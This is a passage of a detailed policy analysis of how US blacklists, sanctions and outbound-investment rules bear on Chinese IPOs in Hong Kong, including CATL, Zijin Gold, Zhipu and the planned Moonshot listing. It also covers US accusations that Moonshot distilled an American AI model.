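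The banks' best point is that the US government had placed few restrictions on CATL. The Treasury could have put the company on the NS-CMIC list if it thought CATL was too dangerous for American investors, but it did not. It seems odd to expect a bank to refuse a client whose batteries the government lets Ford build. This is a better defense of the deal than of the banks' checks on CATL, because a bank that is free to take on a client can still owe investors a proper answer about the client's suppliers.

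Both banks refused to tell the House Select Committee on China what they had earned. Despite a year of letters, subpoenas and bad publicity, they also joined Morgan Stanley in a second CATL offering, which press reports said would be open to American investors.

### Morgan Stanley and Zijin Gold

Morgan Stanley made a similar decision about a company whose parent was on a different US list. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security put Zijin Mining, a Chinese state-controlled mining group, on a list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. US customs officers presume that goods from companies on that list involve forced labour and turn them away unless the importer proves otherwise. Zijin Mining then moved eight foreign gold mines into a subsidiary, Zijin Gold, and floated it in Hong Kong in September with Morgan Stanley as one of two sponsors. The sale raised $3.7 billion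 according to Bloomberg Government's *Morgan Stanley Queried by Congressman Over China Gold Miner IPO* (2025), or about $3.2 billion according to the committee.

Slides obtained by the House Select Committee on China show that Morgan Stanley's bankers told senior executives that Zijin Gold's parent company was on a list that restricted imports but not investment. The executives let the deal proceed. Morgan Stanley told the committee that the money would go to Zijin Gold rather than its parent, that Zijin Gold would own no mines in China, and that none of its mines would export to the United States.

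That defence is more specific than the ones the other banks offered for CATL. But a parent company still gains when a subsidiary it controls can raise billions of dollars for itself, so the two are not completely separate.

### What the committee recommended and what Congress has done

The House Select Committee on China recommended that Congress ban American financial institutions and their foreign affiliates from underwriting or otherwise raising new capital for blacklisted companies from China and other "foreign adversary" countries. The ban would apply to companies on the 1260H list, the NS-CMIC list, the Commerce Department's Entity List, the forced-labour list or the Treasury's main sanctions list. It would cover offerings on any exchange and in any currency, even those closed to American investors, so banks could not provide the service regardless of whose money they raised.

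The committee also wants the Treasury to state explicitly that Americans may not underwrite, sponsor or arrange share sales for companies on the NS-CMIC list. It asked the Treasury to add CATL to that list, which would not require a new law.

Members of Congress have mostly pursued the NS-CMIC list instead of the underwriting ban:

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
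| H.R. 7075 and S. 3640, January 2026 | Put every 1260H company on the NS-CMIC list | Introduced; the House bill went to committee |
| S. 4581, May 2026 | Require the Treasury to add certain other companies or people to the NS-CMIC list | Senate Banking Committee |
| Letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, July 2026 | Mark the ticker symbols of blacklisted companies on US exchanges | Request to the regulator |

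H.R. 7075, the U.S. Congress' *Divesting from Communist China's Military Act of 2026* (2026), and its Senate counterpart would have the strongest effect. The Treasury would have 90 days to add each company the Pentagon names to its list, and a ban on Americans buying the company's shares would start no more than 60 days later, according to PolicyRisk's *S. 3640*. Existing holders would have a year to sell. If this had been law in January 2025, the ban on buying CATL's shares could have started in early June, a few weeks after the IPO, unless the Treasury had acted faster than required.

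Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, sponsored S. 3640 and wrote the July letter with Moolenaar. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that the two asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to begin work on the ticker flags within 60 days. The SEC oversees American exchanges, so the flags would not appear on shares traded in Hong Kong.

None of these proposals would enact the underwriting ban as the committee wrote it, and none appears to have become law. The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Congress did pass one investment law, the COINS Act, but it would not have stopped JPMorgan from underwriting CATL's IPO, according to NTD's *Pentagon Pressed to Add to China Blacklist*.

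### How Moonshot differs

Moonshot does not appear to be on any of the lists in the committee's proposal. The Pentagon added 65 entities to the 1260H list on 8 June 2026, and Moonshot was not among those that law firms and the press named. As of May 2026, the NS-CMIC list had not changed since 2021, according to NTD's *Bill Aims to Keep US Investors Away From Blacklisted CCP Officials*. Moonshot was founded in 2023. In July, American officials discussed putting Moonshot on the Entity List, but they have not announced doing so.

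Two of Moonshot's main shareholders are on the Pentagon's list. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon added Tencent in 2025 and Alibaba in June 2026. Alibaba also supplied the chips Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. These connections don't put Moonshot itself on the list, but a bank making thorough checks would have to ask about them.

| Company | US list when it sold shares | What that list restricts | Treasury's outbound investment rule |
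|---|---|---|---|
| CATL | 1260H list | Mainly Pentagon contracts | Did not cover batteries |
| Zijin Gold | None, but its parent was on the forced-labour list | Imports into the US | Did not cover gold mining |
| Moonshot (planned) | None known | Not applicable | Covers AI; very probably bans buying its unlisted shares |

American banks could legally buy CATL's shares before trading began, whereas buying Moonshot's shares in the same way would very probably be illegal. Yet the committee's proposed ban would have stopped the banks from working for CATL while leaving them free to work for Moonshot, unless the government blacklisted it first. The proposal is based on the government's blacklists, so it doesn't cover an AI company that officials have accused but not listed.

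Whether a company ends up on a list can depend on diplomacy. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of several US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. During that delay, the committee's plan would still have let American banks raise money for any of these companies that was not on one of the other lists.

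Moolenaar can put pressure on a bank without a blacklisting. IANS's *US lawmaker targets banks over Shein IPO* (2026) reported that on 25 August 2026, eight days before Moonshot filed, he called on JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to leave the clothing company Shein's Hong Kong IPO because of allegations of forced labour in its supply chain. He does not appear to have written to Moonshot's banks about its IPO, but the two American ones, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, already know his views from the CATL and Shein listings respectively.

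The House Select Committee on China's findings about the banks' checks may matter more to Moonshot than the list does. Moonshot's sponsors should ask where its processors came from, including the servers in Qingyang that it denies having rented. They will learn nothing if they accept a blanket denial, as CATL's banks did. Independent checks are also risky in China. The committee notes that the authorities raided Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and arrested its staff in 2023. It adds that rules adopted in March 2026 let the authorities act against people who unlawfully gather supply-chain information.

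### Would other banks do the work?

In the House Select Committee on China's *JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America Helped a Chinese Military Company* (2026), Moolenaar objects that the banks give a company "legitimacy and credibility" as well as money. A fund manager in London or Riyadh who cannot read a Chinese company's contracts has to rely partly on the sponsors, which have read them. American banks can also ask clients around the world to buy shares. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, adds in *Wall Street Underwrites China's Top EV Battery Maker* that banks hoping for more Chinese business have a reason to lobby for calmer relations with Beijing.

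One objection is that non-American banks would take over the work. Moonshot reportedly has two already, China International Capital Corporation and Deutsche Bank. The low fees for the CATL offering, which Moolenaar criticised, support this objection. In his *Letter to Jamie Dimon, CEO of JPMorgan Chase & Co*, he asked whether JPMorgan had cut its price to win the Communist Party's favour. But banks also cut their prices when they have competitors, and if several wanted the job, CATL could have replaced the Americans.

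Nobody has tested this, because the American banks stayed in the CATL deal. Shein's history suggests that pressure can move a listing more easily than prevent it. The company failed to list in New York and London, then turned to Hong Kong, where it had enough orders for a sale of up to $1.8 billion days before trading was due to start, according to China Money Network's *House China Committee Chair Urges Wall Street Banks to Withdraw from Shein* (2026). But its valuation had fallen by more than 70% since 2022, and the forced-labour allegations may have contributed.

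Replacing Bank of America and Goldman Sachs would be harder for a very large offering, since Moonshot would need more buyers than Shein did. Without the two banks, Moonshot might have to accept a lower price or sell fewer shares, but that probably wouldn't stop the listing.

The cost to the American banks would also be modest. Constantin called the fees on a $5 billion listing "substantial". Morgan Stanley expected to earn $15.5 million to $23.1 million from Zijin Gold's listing, about 0.5% to 0.7% of the $3.2 billion the committee says Zijin Gold raised. At the same rate, one bank would earn about $24 million to $36 million from a $5 billion Moonshot sale. That is a small sum for a bank of JPMorgan's size, although a bank that refused such work might also lose other Chinese clients.

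An underwriting ban would also make it harder for Congress to investigate these listings. The committee could subpoena the CATL files because the banks were American, and it would have had much more trouble getting them from a Chinese state-owned bank. A ban by itself wouldn't keep American money out of Moonshot, because a pension fund in Ohio could still place its order with Deutsche Bank.

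## Zhipu's listing while on a US trade blacklist

Zhipu had been on the Entity List for almost a year when it sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. If the Commerce Department blacklists Moonshot before its IPO, Zhipu's IPO is the closest precedent. Constantin mentions the blacklisting only as a limit on Zhipu's access to technology, but it also kept American investors out of the IPO.

### What the Entity List stops

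BIS blacklisted Zhipu under a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025 and named 11 Chinese entities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities*. Ten of them were Zhipu and its subsidiaries. TechCentral, a South African technology site, called the blacklisting a last-minute measure of the outgoing Biden administration.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can blacklist a company without proving that it broke a law. The bureau needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will.

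Companies need a licence to supply Zhipu with American goods, foreign goods with more than a small share of controlled American content, or some foreign goods made with American technology, so a supplier in Taiwan may need one too.

The list does not stop a company from selling its own products, borrowing money or issuing shares. It also did not clearly stop Zhipu from renting computing power, which BIS did not then treat as an export. Zhipu said the decision to blacklist it had no factual basis and that it had all the core technology it needed (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*).

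### Who could buy the shares

Zhipu sold 37.4 million shares, about 8.5% of the company, at HK$116.20 each, raising about HK$4.35 billion ($559 million). Eleven cornerstone investors bought more than HK$2.98 billion of the shares, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu. That was over two thirds of the offering, bought before the public could apply.

Hong Kong investors applied for 1,159.5 times the shares on offer to them, and international investors for 15.3 times, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. The first number is less impressive than it sounds because Zhipu had initially set aside only 5% of the offering, worth about HK$217 million, for the Hong Kong public. The international figure is a better guide to demand from large investors.

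Zhipu sold its shares only outside the United States, to buyers who were not US persons under the Treasury's definition. Its lawyers advised that its AI work fell into the category where American investors only have to notify the Treasury. However, because Zhipu was blacklisted, the outbound investment rule banned them from investing. Zhipu warned in its prospectus that the absence of American investors could hurt the share price and make the shares harder to trade.

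The Entity List, a control on goods, therefore kept American money out of Zhipu's IPO eight months before Constantin wrote that such investment was unrestricted. The effect lasted only until trading began, when Zhipu told investors that Americans could buy the shares on the exchange under the exception for publicly traded securities.

Zhipu's exclusion of American investors may have been stricter than it had to be. Zhipu announced the exclusion on 19 December 2025, in an exchange filing under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Four days later, the Treasury clarified that Americans could buy IPO shares that were publicly traded by the time they were delivered. Zhipu left the exclusion unchanged in the prospectus it published on 30 December. Reorganising a global offering in the last week of December to admit investors it did not need would have made little sense. Moonshot's lawyers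 have had a year to study the guidance, so Moonshot might be able to admit American cornerstone investors even if BIS blacklisted it.

The exchange filing lists five overall coordinators, all Chinese: China International Capital Corporation (also the only sponsor), Huatai, BOCOM International, Guotai Junan and China Merchants Securities. The outbound investment rule would have let an American bank arrange the sale, provided it took no shares. But such a bank is useful largely for its access to American investors, which was no use to Zhipu. The fees were also small. Zhipu expected underwriting costs of about HK$130 million ($17 million), split among all its banks. It is hard to say whether the blacklist kept American banks away or the deal had little to offer them.

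### Zhipu's losses and its route to Hong Kong

Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. About 430 million yuan of that was an accounting charge on shares it had issued to earlier investors, but the company was also using up 327 million yuan in cash a month, up from 195 million in 2024.

Zhipu was not about to run out of cash, however. It had raised more than 8.3 billion yuan privately before the IPO. At the end of October 2025, its cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit would have lasted about 27 months at that rate, and the IPO added nearly 12 more months. Zhipu planned to spend 70% of the proceeds on research into general-purpose models.

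In April 2025, Zhipu began preparing to list in Shanghai. It moved to Hong Kong after hearing nothing from the Chinese securities regulator about the Shanghai plan, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). It must have kept both options open for a while, because it submitted its Hong Kong plan to the same regulator on 3 July. The regulator cleared that plan on 15 December, and trading began on 8 January 2026.

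If Moonshot submitted its plan to the regulator when it applied to the exchange on 2 September, the same timetable would give it clearance in mid-February 2027 and a listing around 10 March, just meeting its reported target. Caixin Global reports that as late as 31 December 2025, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, argued in an internal letter that private markets were still more efficient for AI start-ups. By March 2026, the company was talking to banks.

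### Whether the blacklist cost Zhipu chips

Zhipu told investors that the blacklisting had done no material harm, because between 2022 and mid-2025 it had not relied on anything covered by US export rules. That claim could be true even if Zhipu used American chips, because the rules did not cover renting time on Nvidia processors in someone else's data centre.

Zhipu spent 1.15 billion yuan on rented computing services in the first half of 2025, just after the blacklisting, or about 72% of its research and development costs. Its capital spending, which had included servers, fell to 24 million yuan from 105 million in the same period a year earlier. This would fit a company that could no longer buy servers, but Zhipu's capital spending had already dropped from 509 million yuan in 2023 to 133 million in 2024, so the blacklisting may only have continued an existing trend.

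Zhipu's prospectus also warned that the Remote Access Security Act, the bill to control the renting of American chips, could damage its business. The bill would have little effect on a company that ran entirely on Chinese processors. The warning is only weak evidence that Zhipu was renting American chips, because lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus. If it was, BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres now threatens that supply.

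Since the blacklisting, Zhipu has moved at least partly to Chinese hardware and has kept releasing new models, including GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-4.6 that September. The blacklisting probably narrowed its choice of hardware, which may have raised its computing costs, though its accounts don't show by how much.

### MiniMax and the share prices

MiniMax, which was not on the Entity List, went public a day after Zhipu and raised about 10% more, with similar demand from retail investors. Zhipu's shares rose 12.4% on their first day of trading, according to Yicai Global, while MiniMax's more than doubled on theirs.

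The blacklisting may not explain the gap, because the two companies have different businesses. Zhipu mostly installs models for Chinese companies and public bodies, whereas MiniMax sells mainly to consumers outside China. Investors may have preferred MiniMax's business, or its banks may have set the share price too low.

Zhipu's shares rose sharply after their first day of trading. By June 2026 they were 1,717% above the IPO price and the company was worth $119 billion, according to Caproasia's *China Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI (Knowledge Atlas Technology)* (2026). By September its reported value had fallen to $66 billion, still about ten times its value at the IPO. Americans were free to buy the shares throughout this period, but nobody has published how much of the demand came from them.

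In June, Zhipu announced a plan to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas* (2026). That is about four times what it had raised in Hong Kong five months earlier. There is little sign that the blacklisting reduced the amount Zhipu could raise. Its clearest effect was on who could invest in the IPO.

### The distillation accusation against Moonshot

American officials began threatening Moonshot within a week of Kimi K3's release on 16 July 2026. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would look at whether Chinese developers of open-weight models had stolen from American companies. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*.

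The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. He wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.

Kratsios gave no figures for Moonshot comparable to those Anthropic gave when it accused Alibaba of distillation earlier in the year. Anthropic counted 25,000 fraudulent accounts that had 28.8 million interactions with Claude over six weeks. That is about 27 interactions per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so an account would not look suspicious on its own.

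Some AI researchers doubted the accusation because the two models came out so close together. Pre-training a model as large as K3 takes months, so if Moonshot used Fable's outputs at all, it probably did so in the last stages of training. Those stages can be fairly quick, and they are when a model learns much of how to write code and carry out long tasks. Moonshot could therefore have copied some of Fable's skills, but distilling Fable is unlikely to explain most of K3's ability.

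Moonshot has denied both distilling Anthropic's models and using restricted chips, according to *Moonshot files confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO targeting $3B* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. On the Monday after Kratsios's accusation, China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, according to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*. The ministry also cited the short time between the American and Chinese releases.

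The ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry denied that Chinese companies do this while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. Chinese commentators pointed to Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up that trained its first model partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to a commentary cited by Asia Times.

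That example is less damaging than it looks, because Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using Claude to build competing models. Kratsios defended "legitimate" distillation but objected to doing it covertly and on a large scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government punish Chinese companies without restricting the open models that American businesses use. The ministry's complaint of a double standard about consent is stronger, since American developers trained their own models on a great deal of other people's work without asking.

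On 8 September, six days after Moonshot applied to list, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to TNW. The six include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The advisory does not restrict dealings with them, but it adds the agencies' backing to an accusation that Kratsios had made in a social media post. BIS could use the agencies' findings to justify a blacklisting.

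Officials and industry insiders still disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, an explanation that fits K3's timing better.

### What a blacklisting would change for Moonshot

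Blackwell chips are already off-limits to Moonshot, so a blacklisting would hurt it more by cutting off less advanced American technology, including any H200s that Alibaba had bought under licence. Moonshot would also find it harder to get approval for large rentals abroad.

The Hong Kong sale could still go ahead, and as with Zhipu, Americans could buy the shares once they were trading.

Shopifreaks reports that a blacklisting would threaten the deals Moonshot is discussing with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host K3 for a share of the revenue, but the Entity List would not obviously forbid them. The list controls what goes to the listed company. In a hosting deal, Moonshot would send its model to the American companies, and they would only have to send money back.

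In practice, engineers on both sides would probably need to work together, and Amazon could need an export licence to send Moonshot unpublished software or technical details of its processors. A lawyer could perhaps write a deal that avoided this. But all three companies sell to the US government, and they might not want a blacklisted Chinese partner even if the deal were legal. Because anyone can download K3, they could also offer it without working with Moonshot, subject to the model's licence terms, and Moonshot would then lose the income.

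### How sanctions would reach further

Bessent did not say which sanctions he meant. The most severe are blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's property in the United States and prohibit Americans from doing almost any business with it. A narrower option is the Treasury's NS-CMIC list, which bars Americans from buying a company's publicly traded shares. The table compares both with the Entity List.

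| Activity | Entity List | NS-CMIC list | Blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying Moonshot with American technology | Needs a licence, usually refused | Not affected | Illegal for Americans |
| An American buying Moonshot's shares on the Hong Kong exchange | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| An American bank arranging the share sale | Legal if it takes no unlisted shares | Not explicitly banned | Illegal |
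| An American cloud company paying Moonshot a share of revenue | Generally legal | Legal | Illegal |

Blocking sanctions would also affect companies outside the United States. Banks usually settle dollar payments through New York, where American banks would have to stop any that involved Moonshot. Deutsche Bank, which has a large American business, would be unlikely to stay on as a sponsor. Moonshot could still sell shares for Hong Kong dollars through Chinese banks, but to far fewer investors.

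In December 2021, the US Treasury restricted American investment in SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company that had been on the Entity List since 2019, just before it was due to price its Hong Kong IPO. SenseTime excluded American investors, listed a few weeks late, before the end of the month, and raised about $740 million, close to what it had planned. Under a similar restriction, Moonshot would find it harder to replace American investors' money, since it wants to raise at least four times as much.

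The government would also need a legal basis for sanctions. One possibility is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, which provides for sanctions on foreign companies involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. It is doubtful whether the answers Anthropic sells to customers count as trade secrets. Bessent could instead use the president's broader emergency powers, but he would still have to decide how much evidence to publish.

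An unresolved threat of US restrictions may hurt Moonshot's IPO more than a blacklisting would. Zhipu could tell investors exactly which restrictions it was under and what its lawyers thought they meant. Moonshot would have to tell investors that the US government might restrict its suppliers, its shareholders or both at some point after they bought shares. Cornerstone investors would be the most exposed, because they normally promise not to sell for six months.

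### The pause in new blacklistings

The Trump administration has been reluctant to use the Entity List against Chinese companies. Stan reported that in June 2026 it was holding back approved additions to the list, including DeepSeek and CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips.

The interagency panel that approves additions to the blacklist includes officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury. This is according to what appears to be a Reuters report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The report describes the small number of new blacklistings as part of BIS's wider failure to act. Early in 2025 BIS promised to replace a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to American AI chips. It stopped enforcing the old rule without publishing a new one, which may have let chips reach Chinese companies outside China.

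BIS's November rule on overseas data centres partly addresses that criticism. It applies to all companies based in China, so it also avoids the diplomatic problem of naming specific ones. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have added DeepSeek or Moonshot to the Entity List, so the pause seems to have continued, at least for China's best-known AI developers.

The delay was meant to avoid friction with Beijing, and the same concern applies to Moonshot. In its July statement, China's commerce ministry urged Washington to respect what the two countries' presidents had agreed. Blacklisting Moonshot before DeepSeek would also put it ahead of companies that the panel had already approved for blacklisting. Bessent can impose financial sanctions without the panel's approval, so the Treasury could act against Moonshot without any change to the Entity List. But sanctions would provoke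 Beijing at least as much, and the administration has already put off blacklisting to avoid friction, so it seems unlikely to start with a harsher measure.

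## The Treasury's 2026 proposal to ban investment in Chinese AI developers

On 22 October 2026, seven weeks after Constantin wrote that Washington had not restricted the money, the Treasury published a proposal to ban Americans from investing privately in any Chinese company that develops AI. Comments close on 7 December, and the final rule is due by 13 March 2027. The proposal is much stricter on private funding than on share sales like Moonshot's, and it would give American banks some new freedom.

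### The COINS Act

The outbound investment rule was originally based on an executive order by President Biden, which a later president could have revoked. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations, according to the law firm Covington. Its provisions expire after seven years, so the programme will need Congress's approval again in late 2032.

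The Act adds Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela to the countries covered, but this has little practical effect because sanctions already keep most American investors out of them. It also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems (weapons and aircraft that travel at more than five times the speed of sound) to the existing sectors of chips, quantum technology and AI. Congress removed the technical limits that earlier versions of the bill had set for each sector, and left the Treasury to decide which investments are banned and which only have to be reported.

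Few lawyers expected the Treasury to make much use of that freedom. In January 2026 Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) predicted that the Act would not dramatically expand the programme, and Covington described the changes as modest.

The Act also gives investors some things they had wanted. They will be able to ask the Treasury for a non-binding opinion on a planned deal, confidentially if they choose. The Act allows but does not require the Treasury to publish a list of covered companies. It has several exceptions for banks, including an underwriting exception that the Treasury had rejected in 2024.

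### A ban with no computing limit

Under the current rule, an investor has to know roughly how much computation went into a Chinese developer's models. The proposal drops that test. It would ban investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", according to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

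The proposal's use of "super intelligence" is misleading because the term usually means AI far more capable than any person. Stan (2026) explains in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that President Trump signed an order on 29 September renaming AI itself "super intelligence", and that the Treasury adopted the term. The proposal would therefore cover ordinary chatbots. It would also cover software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones that run on an AI model, according to *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group.

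The proposal would make little difference to Moonshot. Kimi K3 very probably exceeds the current limit of 10²⁵ operations, so American funds are already barred from the company's private rounds. The change would remove the doubt, since a fund could no longer argue that Moonshot had stayed under the limit by training K3 on less data than outsiders assume.

Smaller developers would lose much more. An American venture capital firm can now invest in a Chinese start-up without notifying the Treasury if the start-up's general-purpose model took less than 10²³ operations to train. It can also invest in a start-up with a model the size of Kimi K2 if it notifies the Treasury. The proposal would make both investments illegal. It would also bar Americans from investing in a company in Zhipu's position before its IPO, whether or not the company was blacklisted.

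Rhodium Group says the Treasury dropped the computing limits because AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. That is a fair criticism of the current rule. Outside investors can also often only estimate how much computing a model used, as with K3.

The disadvantage is that a Chinese company making a homework app would face the same ban as one building a rival to Claude. The Congressional Research Service reported in March that some American business groups supported the original programme because it was narrowly tailored. The Biden administration often described its technology policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few things. Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury is now extending the controls to more things and making them stricter.

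The Treasury also wants to ban investments that would otherwise require only a notice if the target or one of its affiliates is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba and Tencent are on the list and own shares in Moonshot, but it would not matter whether that makes Moonshot an affiliate, because the AI ban would already cover it. The provision matters more for Chinese chip companies, since some investments in them would still require only a notice. It would not have covered CATL, because batteries are outside the programme.

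### Chinese companies outside China

Under the current rule, a company outside China is generally covered if Chinese owners together hold at least half of it. The Act extends this to companies "subject to the direction or control" of Chinese persons or of the Chinese state, but does not define how much influence that requires. Covington gives the example of a chip manufacturer that is 15% owned by a Chinese company with one representative on its board. An American investor can usually treat that manufacturer as not covered today, but under the Act would have to find out how much influence the Chinese shareholder has.

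The Treasury's version would cover a company if a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct its management through voting shares, a contract or any other means. Coverage would also depend on where a company does most of its business, regardless of its official headquarters.

Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury had in mind Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders that moved its legal home to Singapore. In 2025 the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, joining earlier investors Tencent and HSG, according to the trade publication Foreign Investment Watch. The Treasury reviewed the deal but had trouble justifying the review because Manus was legally no longer Chinese. The new definition would have made the review much easier to justify, provided that the founders or the work were still mainly in China.

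The reference to contracts would also make it harder to rely on an offshore structure like the one Moonshot has been dismantling. The current rule already covered Moonshot's holding company, but the new wording would also cover companies whose Chinese connection is harder to show from their ownership or accounts. Rhodium Group says these include many biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

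### Americans at foreign firms

Americans who work at foreign firms already have to stay out of investments that would be illegal for an American fund. The proposal would also require them to notify the Treasury personally when they direct a foreign firm's investment that requires a notice. This notice requirement would have little direct effect on AI, because the Treasury would ban most AI investments outright. But the existing duty would expand, since Americans at foreign funds now have to stay out of deals with the largest Chinese developers and would have to stay out of private deals with all of them.

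That might make foreign funds wary of employing Americans in senior jobs. Rhodium Group expects complaints that the rules turn US staff into liabilities and leave American companies at a disadvantage. It thinks Washington will respond by pressing its trading partners to adopt similar restrictions.

### Private rounds, IPO shares and underwriting

The Associated Press reported that the proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including purchases of stock (ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026)). The exclusion for stock purchases follows the Act, which keeps the exception for publicly traded shares, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The table compares how the current rule, the Act and the proposal would affect a company like Moonshot.

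| What the American investor or bank does | Current rule | Under the Act and the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shares in a private round | Very probably illegal for Moonshot; legal with a notice, or without one, for many smaller developers | Illegal for any covered AI developer, above $50,000 |
| Buys IPO shares that are publicly traded on delivery | Legal | Legal if the Treasury keeps its December 2025 reading |
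| Buys shares on the exchange after listing | Legal | Legal |
| Takes shares briefly, before trading starts, in order to resell them | Very probably illegal for Moonshot | Legal under the Act's exception for underwriting |
| Arranges the sale without taking shares | Legal | Legal |

The proposal would narrow the gap in private funding rounds. American funds could not invest in even a small Chinese AI developer, except by taking a tiny stake. They would also find it harder to avoid the rule by investing in a company that had moved to Singapore.

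The proposal would leave the gap for IPO shares largely unchanged. But exactly when the shares are delivered would matter more, because it would determine whether Americans could take part in the IPO of any Chinese AI company. At present, an American who receives a small developer's shares an hour too early may only have to file a notice. The Treasury could settle the timing question with a sentence in the final rule, or answer a bank privately through the new system of advisory opinions.

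The gap is wider for underwriting, where Congress overruled the Treasury on banks that take unlisted shares for a short time. The Act permits "the temporary acquisition of an equity interest" if the sole purpose is underwriting, so Bank of America could promise to buy Moonshot's unsold shares and take delivery before the listing. The length of "temporary" could matter if the sale went badly, because a bank might have to hold the unsold shares for months to avoid a large loss, and it would then look much like an investor.

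The exception is odd in a law that, according to Rhodium Group, came out of work by the House Select Committee on China. Five months after Congress passed the exception, the committee proposed banning banks from any underwriting for blacklisted Chinese companies.

One power in the Act could cover listed shares. The president may bar Americans from buying "significant amounts of equity or debt" in Chinese companies that are on certain government lists or do a lot of work in specified defence or surveillance sectors. Covington notes that the president largely had this power already and does not have to use it. Another law firm, Freshfields, warns that the government could also target people who only facilitate an investment, which the current programme does not do. Moonshot does not appear to be on any of the relevant lists, so for now the power threatens its IPO only if officials decide to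 apply it to the company.

The proposal would give Moonshot's competitors an even stronger reason to list early. Most start-ups are too small to list, so they would lose the private money. But the proposal would make Hong Kong more attractive to a company about the size Zhipu was in 2025. On this point, Constantin's criticism would be stronger after the reform than when she made it.

Moonshot may list too soon to be affected by the proposed rule. The current rule stays in force until the Treasury finishes the new one, and the changes will not be retroactive, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. If Moonshot lists in the first quarter of 2027, as it reportedly hopes to, its banks will probably have to work under the current underwriting terms, which are stricter than the proposed ones, so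 a delay of a few months could help them.

### About 100 notices and one fine

Venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals filed about 100 notices of investments in Chinese chips and AI in the programme's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is about 57 a year, whereas the Treasury had expected some 180 investors a year to file.

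The number may be low because the rule has put investors off, because some are not reporting their deals, or because there was less American investment to report. Rhodium Group was already describing a decline in US investment in China in 2023, when Biden signed his order, so the rule may have restricted money that was leaving anyway. The Treasury says it has been watching for deals that investors failed to report or that might have been illegal, but it has not said how many it found.

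The Treasury has announced one penalty under its Outbound Investment Security Program. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, put $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for robots. Amidi is the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley investor in start-ups. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that the Treasury fined Amidi for not notifying it of the investment. The Treasury issued the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

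A fine of more than twice the investment should persuade other investors to file their paperwork. It is less informative about the bans, since Amidi's offence was failing to report an investment it was allowed to make. Under the proposal, Amidi would probably have had to prevent the investment, because Noematrix develops AI and the sum was above $50,000.

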